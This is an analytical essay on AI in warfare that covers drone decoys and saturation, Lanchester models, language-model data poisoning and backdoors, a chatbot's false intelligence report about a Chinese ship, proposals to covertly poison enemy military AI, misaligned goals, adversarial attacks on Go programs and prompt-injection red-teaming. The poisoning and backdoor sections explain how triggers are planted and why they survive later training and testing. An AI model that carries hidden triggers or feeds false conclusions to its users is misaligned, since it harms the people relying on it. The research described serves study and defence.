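Discrimination does not have to be perfect to help. A classifier that flags 90 of the armed drones and 30 of the decoys gives the defenders 120 targets, which is as many as they can engage, and only 10 armed drones get through. But if all 200 objects are armed, 80 get through however good the classifier is, because armed drones, unlike decoys, can saturate the defenses without deceiving the classifier.

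Arming a few decoys reduces the value of the classifier. Suppose that 10 of the 100 Gerberas carry warheads and look the same as the rest. The defenders destroy every Shahed and use their remaining 20 kills on Gerberas at random, so eight armed Gerberas get through on average.

Russia uses decoys most heavily in its largest raids, as the calculation suggests. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, 353 of 653 drones were decoys, whereas in small raids up to 80% of the drones could be armed. But the largest raids usually had the lowest hit rates. Anokhin counted 60 hits that night, or 20% of the armed drones, compared with 29% for December as a whole. In raids of 100 to 200 drones, the hit rate could reach 70% to 80%.

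These figures do not show that saturation failed. Small raids often hit places near the front, where drones have less distance to cover, while mass raids go deep into Ukraine and usually include missiles. Anokhin argues that the drones' main purpose in mass raids is to exhaust the defences so that more missiles get through. The missiles' success is therefore a better measure of saturation, but it does not depend on the drones alone. In July 2026 Russia launched 15% fewer drones than in June, yet missile interception rates fell and the missiles did far more damage. A shortage of interceptors can let missiles through even when there are fewer drones to distract the defence.

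Cheap interceptor drones have made it much less wasteful for Ukraine to fire at a decoy. The Sting interceptor costs about $2,500, according to War on the Rocks. At the average success rate of 70%, that is about $3,600 per drone destroyed, excluding crews and radars. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. By February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the drones Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*).

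Jet-powered drones then escaped many of these interceptors. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), using Texty's data, reported that Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine stopped about 55% of the 2,730 launched in September. On 6 December, its commander-in-chief put the rate at 80% or more, compared with 95% to 100% for ordinary Shaheds (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026). F-16s made 40% of the jet-powered drone kills, and he said supplying the fighters with air-to-air missiles was a problem.

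Speed helped drones get through in one week in November. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reported that 1,126 of just over 1,900 drones were jet-powered. Ukraine failed to stop 255 of the jets and about 70 of the other drones, so jets made up 59% of the drones and 78% of those that got through. Telling Shaheds from Gerberas more reliably would have done little to stop those jets. All these rates are claims by Ukrainian officials, who have reasons both to reassure the public and to ask allies for more missiles.

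### Iran's changing salvoes in 2025

An attacker can also use a raid to learn where a defence is weak. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired several hundred ballistic missiles at Israel. It began with large barrages, mostly at night, then moved to smaller ones at varying times, launched from more places at a wider spread of targets. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported data from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, showing that about 8% of the missiles got past Israeli defences in the first half of the war and about 16% in the second. Some analysts concluded that Iran had found gaps by trial and error.

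The rise in the success rate fits that reading, but several other changes could have produced it. Israeli strikes on launchers would have forced Iran to fire smaller salvoes from different places, whether or not it was probing. Iran also used more advanced missiles later in the war. Israel may have saved interceptors by letting more missiles fall where it expected little damage. Showing that Iran was probing would require evidence that it compared the results of different salvoes and then repeated the patterns that worked. The public figures show only that its tactics and its success rate changed over the same few days.

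The evidence that Russia can learn from its raids is better. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) describes opening waves of attack drones and decoys meant to "probe and saturate" Ukraine's defences, followed closely by cruise missiles. Anokhin lists video reconnaissance among the decoys' purposes. A decoy with a camera and a working link can show where the defenders fired from, even if they shoot it down.

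### Lanchester's square law

In Ukraine and Israel, the incoming weapons mostly did not shoot back at the interceptors. When two forces can destroy each other, military analysts often use a model that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester developed around the time of the First World War. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains his central result that, with modern weapons, a force twice as large is four times as powerful. Each additional aircraft adds to a side's fire and gives the enemy one more target.

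Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report with several co-authors, recommended that the US military look for ways to use AI that exploit mass and deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report used Lanchester's law to compare 300 advanced autonomous fighters with 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. Let *G* be the number of fighters, *C* the number of drones and *k* the rate at which one drone destroys fighters. Then:

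d*G*/d*t* = −*kC* and d*C*/d*t* = −9*kG*

It follows that 9*G*² − *C*² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger term at the start wins if both fight to the end. The fighters start with 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones with 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 left.

The ninefold advantage comes from comparing the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The RAND team suggested that this is about the largest advantage a side can expect over a sophisticated opponent. The result depends heavily on that judgement, because the fighters would win if each were just over ten times as lethal.

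Cost is the stronger part of the argument. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that one crewed Chinese J-20 costs as much as 4.7 robotic fighters roughly in the class of the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 J-20s. If each of the 300 fighters cost as much as a J-20, the drones would be about a third cheaper in total.

Under the square law, losses depend on numbers as well as lethality. In RAND's example, 300 advanced fighters destroy 646 drones and are all lost, a ratio of about two to one rather than the nine to one that ScienceBlog describes.

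The square law assumes that every surviving aircraft can find and fire at an enemy, that its lethality stays constant, and that aircraft do not waste shots on the same target. If only a few aircraft can fight at once, the battle becomes a series of duels and Lanchester's linear law fits better. The fighters would then kill nine drones for each fighter lost, destroying all 950 drones and losing about 106 fighters, so the choice of law reverses the result. The square law also gives only average losses, so it cannot support ScienceBlog's claim that the cheaper force wins "every time".

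The square law fits one-way attack drones particularly badly, because each can attack only once. The naval officer Wayne Hughes's salvo equations describe them better. In their simplest form, the equations subtract the number of weapons a defence can stop from the number that arrive. The defence stops every weapon up to its limit and the rest get through, as with the 150 drones and 120 kills.

### Links and shared software

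A swarm depends on its communication links, and the drones used in Ukraine already show some of the problems this causes. Russia has fitted more Shaheds with cameras and radio modems so that operators can change their routes in flight. Anokhin suggests that the need for special equipment and trained operators may have limited the number of launches. Jamming can also cut the connection. According to Kyiv Dialogue, the newer Geran-4 can keep tracking its target if it loses contact on the final approach. This helps that drone continue its attack but does not coordinate it with others.

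A true swarm also needs links between its members. Linking every drone in a group of 200 directly to every other would take 19,900 connections. Designers can reduce this number by having each drone communicate only with its neighbours, but information then takes longer to spread through the swarm. If jamming cuts the links, the drones may keep flying but no longer be able to divide up the targets. In the earlier example of 100 drones and 100 targets, this loss of coordination alone would let 37 targets escape. In RAND's comparison, jamming that halved each drone's lethality would turn the drones' victory into a clear defeat.

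Shared software creates another weakness. Suppose a decoy fools a drone's recognition model 10% of the time. If 200 drones made independent errors, about 20 would attack the decoy. But drones with the same model, looking at the same object from similar angles, will tend to make the same error. In most raids hardly any would attack the decoy, and in a few nearly all of them would. The average would still be about 20, but the defender would have some chance of diverting nearly the entire raid.

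Large raids also leave wreckage. Ukrainian intelligence worked out the Gerbera-2's design and traced many of its parts by examining recovered drones. If a recognition model survived in one crashed drone, the defender could use it to compute patterns that fool every other drone running the same software. Fitting the drones with several different models would reduce the number fooled, though a pattern computed on one model often fools others.

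## Corrupting the data a system learns from and consults

Decoys and computed patterns act on a finished system while it is in use. An opponent can also corrupt the examples used to train a model, which is called data poisoning, or the records that a finished system looks up. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark on a vehicle. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but an insider could also do it by altering the model directly. False records leave the model unchanged, but its answer is wrong because it relies on false information.

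| | Access the attacker needs | When the system errs | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The training data, or a public source from which developers collect it | Whenever it meets the kind of input affected | Until developers retrain without the corrupted data, though further clean training may weaken it |
| Backdoor | The training data, the training process or the model itself | Only when the trigger appears | As long as the model stays in use, unless later training removes it |
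| False material in a consulted source | Any source that the finished system reads | When a query brings up the false material | Until someone corrects the source, though reports based on it may still circulate |

How hard it is for an attacker to reach training data depends mostly on where the data come from. Developers collect much of the text for general language models from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Secret drone footage used to train a target recogniser is much harder to reach. An attacker would probably need help from an insider or a contractor who labels the footage, or a way into the computers that store it.

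### Why a few examples can be enough

Training rewards a model for agreeing with its labels, including the false ones. Suppose a share *p* of the launcher images in a training set carry the label "launcher", the rest carry the false label "truck", and nothing in the images separates the two groups. If the model reports "launcher" with confidence *q*, its average loss is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

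which is smallest when *q* = *p*. An attacker who changes 100 labels out of 1,000 therefore reduces the model's confidence to about 90%, and it still reports a launcher. Reversing the answer would take more than 500 false labels, which somebody would probably notice.

A backdoor can need far fewer corrupted images. Suppose the attacker adds 100 images of launchers that all have an unusual mark and are labeled "truck". No clean image shows a launcher with that mark, so the model learns to connect the mark with the label. Adding a million clean images would not contradict this connection, because none of them contains the mark. Unmarked launchers still have correct labels, so the model passes ordinary tests.

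Souly's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and other institutions, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. No backdoor succeeded with 100 documents.

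For the largest model, 250 documents were enough for the attack, and they made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training, when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Whether the trigger made the model comply depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

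Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and any user would notice it. An attacker would gain more from a planning model that quietly left one unit out of its assessments. The team did not test whether teaching this takes more documents, and their models were small by 2026 standards.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then train it further on smaller sets of examples and rewards to make it useful and safe. If this later training is clean, it might overwrite a backdoor. Souly's team found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German, but they did not test a realistic version of the later training.

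*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data of models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then put the models through three stages of clean training. In the larger model, the clean training barely weakened either of two backdoors, but the attacker's choice of trigger made a large difference. With one trigger, the model gave the attacker's chosen output on 92% of prompts after the first clean stage and 93% after the last. With the other, the figures were 13% and 11%.

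Ordinary testing would not have revealed the corruption. Without a trigger, the poisoned models gave the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples. After the initial training, the larger poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The 92% figure overstates how dependable the backdoor was, because it counts a prompt as a success if the attacker's output appeared at least once in 32 tries. The chance on each try could be as low as 8% if it were the same for every prompt (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93), or much higher if the backdoor worked every time on most prompts. A rate of 8% could do serious damage in software that answers thousands of queries a day, but it would be little use to an attacker who needs a failure at one particular moment.

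According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), some researchers have used training on clean data to weaken backdoors with few resources, while others have found backdoors that survive it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to a trigger, and the behaviour survived safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

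No experiment described here shows that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor that also survives later training. The poisoned share in the 2026 experiment was about 600 times the share in Souly's largest model. Even so, an army that adapts a commercial model cannot count on its own training to remove a backdoor, especially since testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find it.

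### Mixing classified, commercial and public data

The language model in a decision-support system can answer from stored records as well as from its training. Software searches the records for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer from them. An attacker who gets a false document into those records can influence the model's answers without access to the model, as long as the document matches a question that somebody asks.

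Connecting more records makes a system's answers more useful. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) gives the example of a system that the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 against roadside bombs. It combined intercepted communications with satellite images, reports from the ground and material from raids. Processing the data in Iraq got information to soldiers in hours or even minutes, instead of days or weeks.

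Keeping data in separate systems also has drawbacks. Investigators of the strike on the school in Minab found that the targeting process had missed an analyst's note and that some systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Information that could have saved the school did not reach the people who needed it.

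Each new source also gives an attacker another way in. If each of Maven's 179 data sources had an independent one-in-200 chance of carrying a planted record in a given month, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.995¹⁷⁹, or 59%. With ten sources it would be 5%. The real chances are unknown and surely differ between sources, since planting a record in a classified database takes an insider or a break-in, while anyone can post on a public website. AI has also made it cheaper to produce fake images and forged documents in bulk, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out.

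Extra sources can expose a forgery only if they are independent. Suppose the odds that a ship carries weapons start at 1 to 100, and each source is twice as likely to report weapons when they are on board as when they are not. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and raise the probability to 91%. If all ten repeat one forged document, they should count as one report, and the probability should be only 2%. Software that counts the copies separately would still put it at 91%.

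By 2024, thousands of American analysts were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that ran on unclassified public and commercial data (Fortune, 2024). Forgeries in public data could have reached Osiris, but its answers did not combine them with secret intercepts. By 2026, at least one American analyst was using a chatbot on public and secret data together.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) give the first-hand account in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*,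 for CNN.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* retells CNN's account of how the error happened. An analyst in US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

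The public evidence suggests that the system made an error, not that someone planted false data. CNN's sources blamed the chatbot, and neither Hindustan Times nor the AFP news agency mentions anyone falsifying the manifest or the intercepts. Some coverage refers to a general fear of "corrupted data" but does not report that it happened in this ship's case.

The account relies on four anonymous sources. According to the AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. The AFP report therefore does not support Homeland Security News Wire's statement that the suspected cargo was bound for Iran.

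The incident still shows how far a false claim can spread. The standard format probably made a chatbot's guess look like an analyst's finding. One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and some officials said AI was adding to the pressure to report quickly, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

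A forged manifest might have been harder to stop. Officials presumably found the mistake by comparing the report with the intelligence behind it, which did not support the claim. If someone had planted a false manifest, the report would have matched the intelligence. The officials would have needed to ask where the manifest came from or check the cargo another way.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior US official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, a backdoor in one commercial model could end up in many government tools, even if the agencies protected their own data.

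### The case for poisoning an enemy's models

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison the military AI of opponents such as China and Russia. Enemy drones trained on corrupted images might fail to recognise American vehicles. The poisoning could begin in peacetime, so that the enemy's systems would already be unreliable when a war started. Conti also expected poisoning to cost much less than detecting and repairing it.

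He proposed treating such operations as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires the president's formal approval and notice to Congress. He thought an engineer working inside the opponent's programme would be most likely to succeed, but would also be the hardest and riskiest option. Grossman and Goldman argue more broadly that armed forces should compete to degrade each other's data analysis as well as to improve their own. Chinese planners already list corrupting data among their "counter-AI" methods.

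Poison placed in public data would be hard to confine to a military target. Souly's results suggest that the same few hundred documents could affect models of very different sizes, so civilian models and the attacker's own might pick up the backdoor if they are trained on the same web pages. Conti proposes choosing triggers that appear only in clearly defined military situations. This would limit when the backdoor activates but not how many models contain it. Working through an insider in one laboratory would confine the poison better, but that kind of access is the hardest to get.

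Damaging a military model can also harm civilians. A recogniser that no longer identifies American trucks correctly may lead its owner to fire at something else. Conti accepts that a corrupted system could cause physical destruction, and that an enemy whose weapon killed civilians might blame the United States if it found signs of interference. Homeland Security News Wire lists economic losses and escalation as further risks. A government that found a foreign backdoor in its targeting software could reasonably suspect that an attack was coming. It might strike first, or rush a replacement into service without proper testing.

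The attacker would also struggle to find out whether the operation had worked. The enemy might filter out the corrupted examples or replace the model, and Conti says that both China and Russia are developing such defences. Suppose the poison has an even chance of entering the training data, then an even chance of surviving later training, and the trigger then has an even chance of working on the day. The overall chance of success is one in eight, and a commander would be unwise to send a convoy past enemy drones on those odds. Testing the trigger on an enemy drone beforehand would give some evidence, but might also reveal the trigger. Conti says that poisoning could make misidentification more likely but would not guarantee it, and he suggests combining it with camouflage and decoys.

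Two of the benefits Conti describes conflict. A backdoor is useful in battle only while the enemy does not know about it. But Conti also wants the enemy to lose confidence in its AI and go back to slower human decisions, which requires the enemy to suspect tampering. An enemy that suspects tampering has reason to retrain its models and retaliate in kind. Conti warns that the United States is particularly exposed to retaliation because its forces rely on open, commercial and foreign data.

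Conti names no operation in which a state has poisoned an opponent's military AI, and Souly's team, Grossman and Goldman, and Homeland Security News Wire describe no confirmed wartime case. An undetected operation would leave no public record, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Sabotage and wrong aims

A model can behave as if it had been sabotaged even when no one has tampered with it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by the Center for a New American Security, separates compromised models, which an adversary has tampered with, from misaligned ones, which pursue an unintended aim. Misalignment can arise from ordinary training. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to run through obstacle courses and collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned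 to go right because nothing in its training distinguished that aim from getting the coin.

In both kinds of model, the fault can stay hidden until conditions change. A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the coin program looked successful until the coin moved. Engineers cannot find the fault by reading the model's code, because its behaviour comes from a vast number of learned parameters. If a saboteur had put every coin at the right-hand end, the program would have learned the same thing. Engineers could tell sabotage from accident only with a record of who chose the training courses and why.

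Poisoned and misaligned models need different repairs. Removing an adversary's data and retraining may fix a poisoned model, but clean data would not have helped the coin program unless the coins were in more varied places. CNAS adds that making a misaligned model more capable can make it worse, because it then pursues the wrong aim more effectively. More varied tests are a reasonable way to look for a wrong aim, which can show up wherever the learned and intended aims differ. They are less likely to expose a backdoor, because the attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would think of.

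An army whose targeting software suddenly fails in wartime may not have time to find out whether the enemy sabotaged the software or the army trained it badly. It may retaliate for sabotage that never happened, or mistake sabotage for a training error and rebuild the model from the same corrupted data.

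## Exploiting systems that plan

A planning system can give bad advice because its information is false, or because it chooses badly from accurate information. Suppose a planner recommends the northern of two roads for a supply convoy, and enemy guns there destroy the convoy. If forged reports had placed those guns beside the southern road, a better planner would also have chosen the northern one, because the evidence favored it. The planner is at fault if the reports correctly showed the guns in the north.

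Decoys, false signals and planted records all create a false picture of the situation. The error reaches the plan because a staff builds its own courses of action around its prediction of what the enemy will do, as Park, Shim and Kim explain in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026).

An opponent who knows how a planner responds to a certain situation can exploit that response by creating the situation, without falsifying anything. Reflexive control works in much the same way on a human commander. To study this flaw on its own, researchers need a contest in which neither side can falsify what the other sees, such as Go, where both players see the whole board.

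### Exploitability

Exploitability is the amount that an opponent who plays the best possible reply wins beyond the value of the game. The value is what that opponent would win on average if both sides played perfectly. For a strategy *s*,

exploitability of *s* = (opponent's average winnings with the best reply to *s*) − (value of the game to the opponent).

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value is zero, because a player who picks each shape a third of the time cannot lose on average. Suppose a player instead picks rock half the time and the other two shapes a quarter each. Always playing paper against them earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock earns nothing, and scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore the best reply, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

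A strategy can reliably beat one particular player and lose to nearly everyone else. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, but anyone who notices the pattern can play scissors and win every round.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires following every possible continuation of the game, which is infeasible for Go, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead trained a program to find strong replies, and it learned to exploit a version of the game-playing program AlphaZero. Because a better reply may exist, such a program's winnings give only a minimum for the exploitability, and its failure to find an exploit does not prove the planner safe.

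### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead from those moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

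Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The result is called an adversarial policy, a way of playing that wins by exploiting one opponent's errors. The attacking program started by playing random moves against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The team began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

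The first successful attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring by tricking KataGo into passing when ending the game would give the attacker more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the team barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

Training against the repaired version produced a different attack, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays much better than the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, roughly 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

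KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, so anyone relying on it would get almost no warning.

The attacker is a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. A person can see that the ring is in danger and protect it, and the attacker's other moves are too weak to win without the capture. The strategy works only against opponents that have the flaw it exploits.

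Humans can copy the attack. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the game records and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the same attack against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

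### Defences in Go

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even at only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

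*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network starts from small neighbourhoods, which its developer had suggested might be why it misjudged large rings. The table shows how ring attackers did after they were newly trained against each defence, and includes the earlier result from Wang and colleagues.

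| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 network | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that beat the December 2023 network 65% of the time won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary. Another attacker, trained from an early starting point against the network produced by the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

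Training KataGo to resist any one attack took little computing, but finding enough different attacks to teach it to resist attacks in general required much more. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. One new attacker exposed a flaw unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

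The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that the training method was the cause. A program that trains only against itself seldom sees the positions a very different player would create. *ResTNet* (2024) reported that a network combining both designs greatly reduced the success of a ring attacker that had been winning 70% of the time. Tseng's team noted that this hybrid was still vulnerable to some ring positions. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for current versions.

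More recent work on language models gives some reason for optimism. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training in which an attacking model and a defending model improved together. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to take over the behaviour of a model that reads it. Defenders trained this way became steadily more resistant on tests outside their training, and were ultimately more robust than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn. This suggests that many varied attacks can teach a general defence, as Tseng's team hoped. Their own test was stricter, however, because they trained a new attacker against each finished system.

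### Carrying the result over to war

The Go experiments show that a planner can be superhuman on average and still have a flaw that a beginner would avoid. Such flaws should be easy to prevent in Go, because the rules are fixed, the board is visible and the programs train against an opponent that plays to win. A military planning system has to work from uncertain reports and choose among far more actions. Developers would probably train it partly in simulations against copies of itself or a scripted enemy, so it may have flaws like KataGo's.

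Ordinary use might not reveal such flaws either. Enthusiasts and professionals played KataGo for about three years before the attack appeared, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw earlier. A staff that tried a planner in a few exercises would have much less chance of finding one.

The main objection is that no army can play millions of practice games against the enemy's real planner. Without a copy, the attacker has to practise on something similar. The team's program won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two Go programs it had not trained against. Those wins are remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs, but they are too rare for a commander to rely on in battle.

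The human results weaken this objection. Once the Go expert understood the flaw, he could exploit it without playing millions of games, and the same idea worked on programs whose networks he could not inspect. An army might therefore study a captured or commercial planner, find what fools it and try the same idea on the enemy's version. But war differs from Go because terrain, weapons and aims change between battles, so a trick that depends on one arrangement may never be usable.

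Simple habits also take far fewer observations to discover than the ring attack did. A player who chooses evenly among rock, paper and scissors has only about a 4% chance of playing rock 15 or more times in 30 rounds, while the biased player averages 15, so an opponent could begin to suspect the bias after a few dozen rounds. If a planner always sent convoys along the shortest road, an opponent would notice even sooner.

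The attacker must also be fairly sure that software is making the decision. Suppose an ordinary attack succeeds 50% of the time, whether software or officers plan the defence. A trick aimed at the software succeeds 90% of the time if the defenders follow its plan, but only 10% if officers overrule it. The trick is the better choice only if the chance that the defenders follow the software exceeds 50%. Uncertainty about who decides therefore gives the defenders some protection, but they lose it if their officers approve whatever the software proposes.

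Officers can overrule a bad plan only if they recognise it, and an officer who has seen strange recommendations succeed may accept one that is wrong. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey argued for narrow uses in which people still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. This restriction is sensible, but it gives up some of the benefit of a planner that is better than its users.

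An online US Marine Corps tournament scheduled for December 2026 to April 2027 may provide evidence from a military game. Service members are due to play against a planner that uses game theory and adapts during play. Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that a language model would help the players review their games. Players would have four months to search for patterns in the planner's play, although these may be harder to find than in a frozen copy of KataGo because the planner adapts.

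### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that machine errors were on par with human ones in the first experiment, in 2025. In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools that match aircraft and weapons to targets.

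The machines produced 10 courses of action in about 8 seconds, while staff using traditional methods produced 3 in about 16 minutes. The machines were therefore about 400 times faster per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that not all the machine plans were viable and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. The software could make that mistake because it ignored the weather data or because nobody had supplied them.

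The official account was more favourable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also contained many errors.

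Checking the plans takes up much of the time that the software saves. If 7 of 10 machine plans are valid and an officer needs two minutes to check each of the 10, the staff has seven usable plans after about 20 minutes, or one every 2.9 minutes. People writing plans by hand took 5.3 minutes each. If all of theirs were valid, the machine's speed advantage falls from 400 times to less than two. An officer who needs only one valid plan can stop checking once they find it, after about three minutes on average.

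In DASH-3, held in September 2025, people and software tools had to produce fuller courses of action, including support such as refuelling and cyber operations. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley, reports that the best tool's plans were 97% viable, while people's plans were 48% viable and took about 19 minutes. The organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant answers).

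The experiment's conditions favoured the AI tools. The organisers deliberately gave the human planners unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new documents and very little time. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reported that the company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. The data were unclassified substitutes for the data the planners normally use. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations. The organisers also added weather by hand, as closed airfields and delays, so the 97% figure does not show that the tools would now avoid the infrared mistake.

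In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool into one process. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added the support each option needed. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Connecting tools also compounds their errors. If each is right 90% of the time and nobody corrects its output, all three are right only 73% of the time.

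These trials measured speed, the number of plans and their validity, not resistance to deception. The published accounts mention no opponent who planted false reports or studied the tools' typical behavior. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund as saying that a later experiment "focused on game theory" and posed ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That experiment is closer to a test of exploitability, but the account gives no performance figures.

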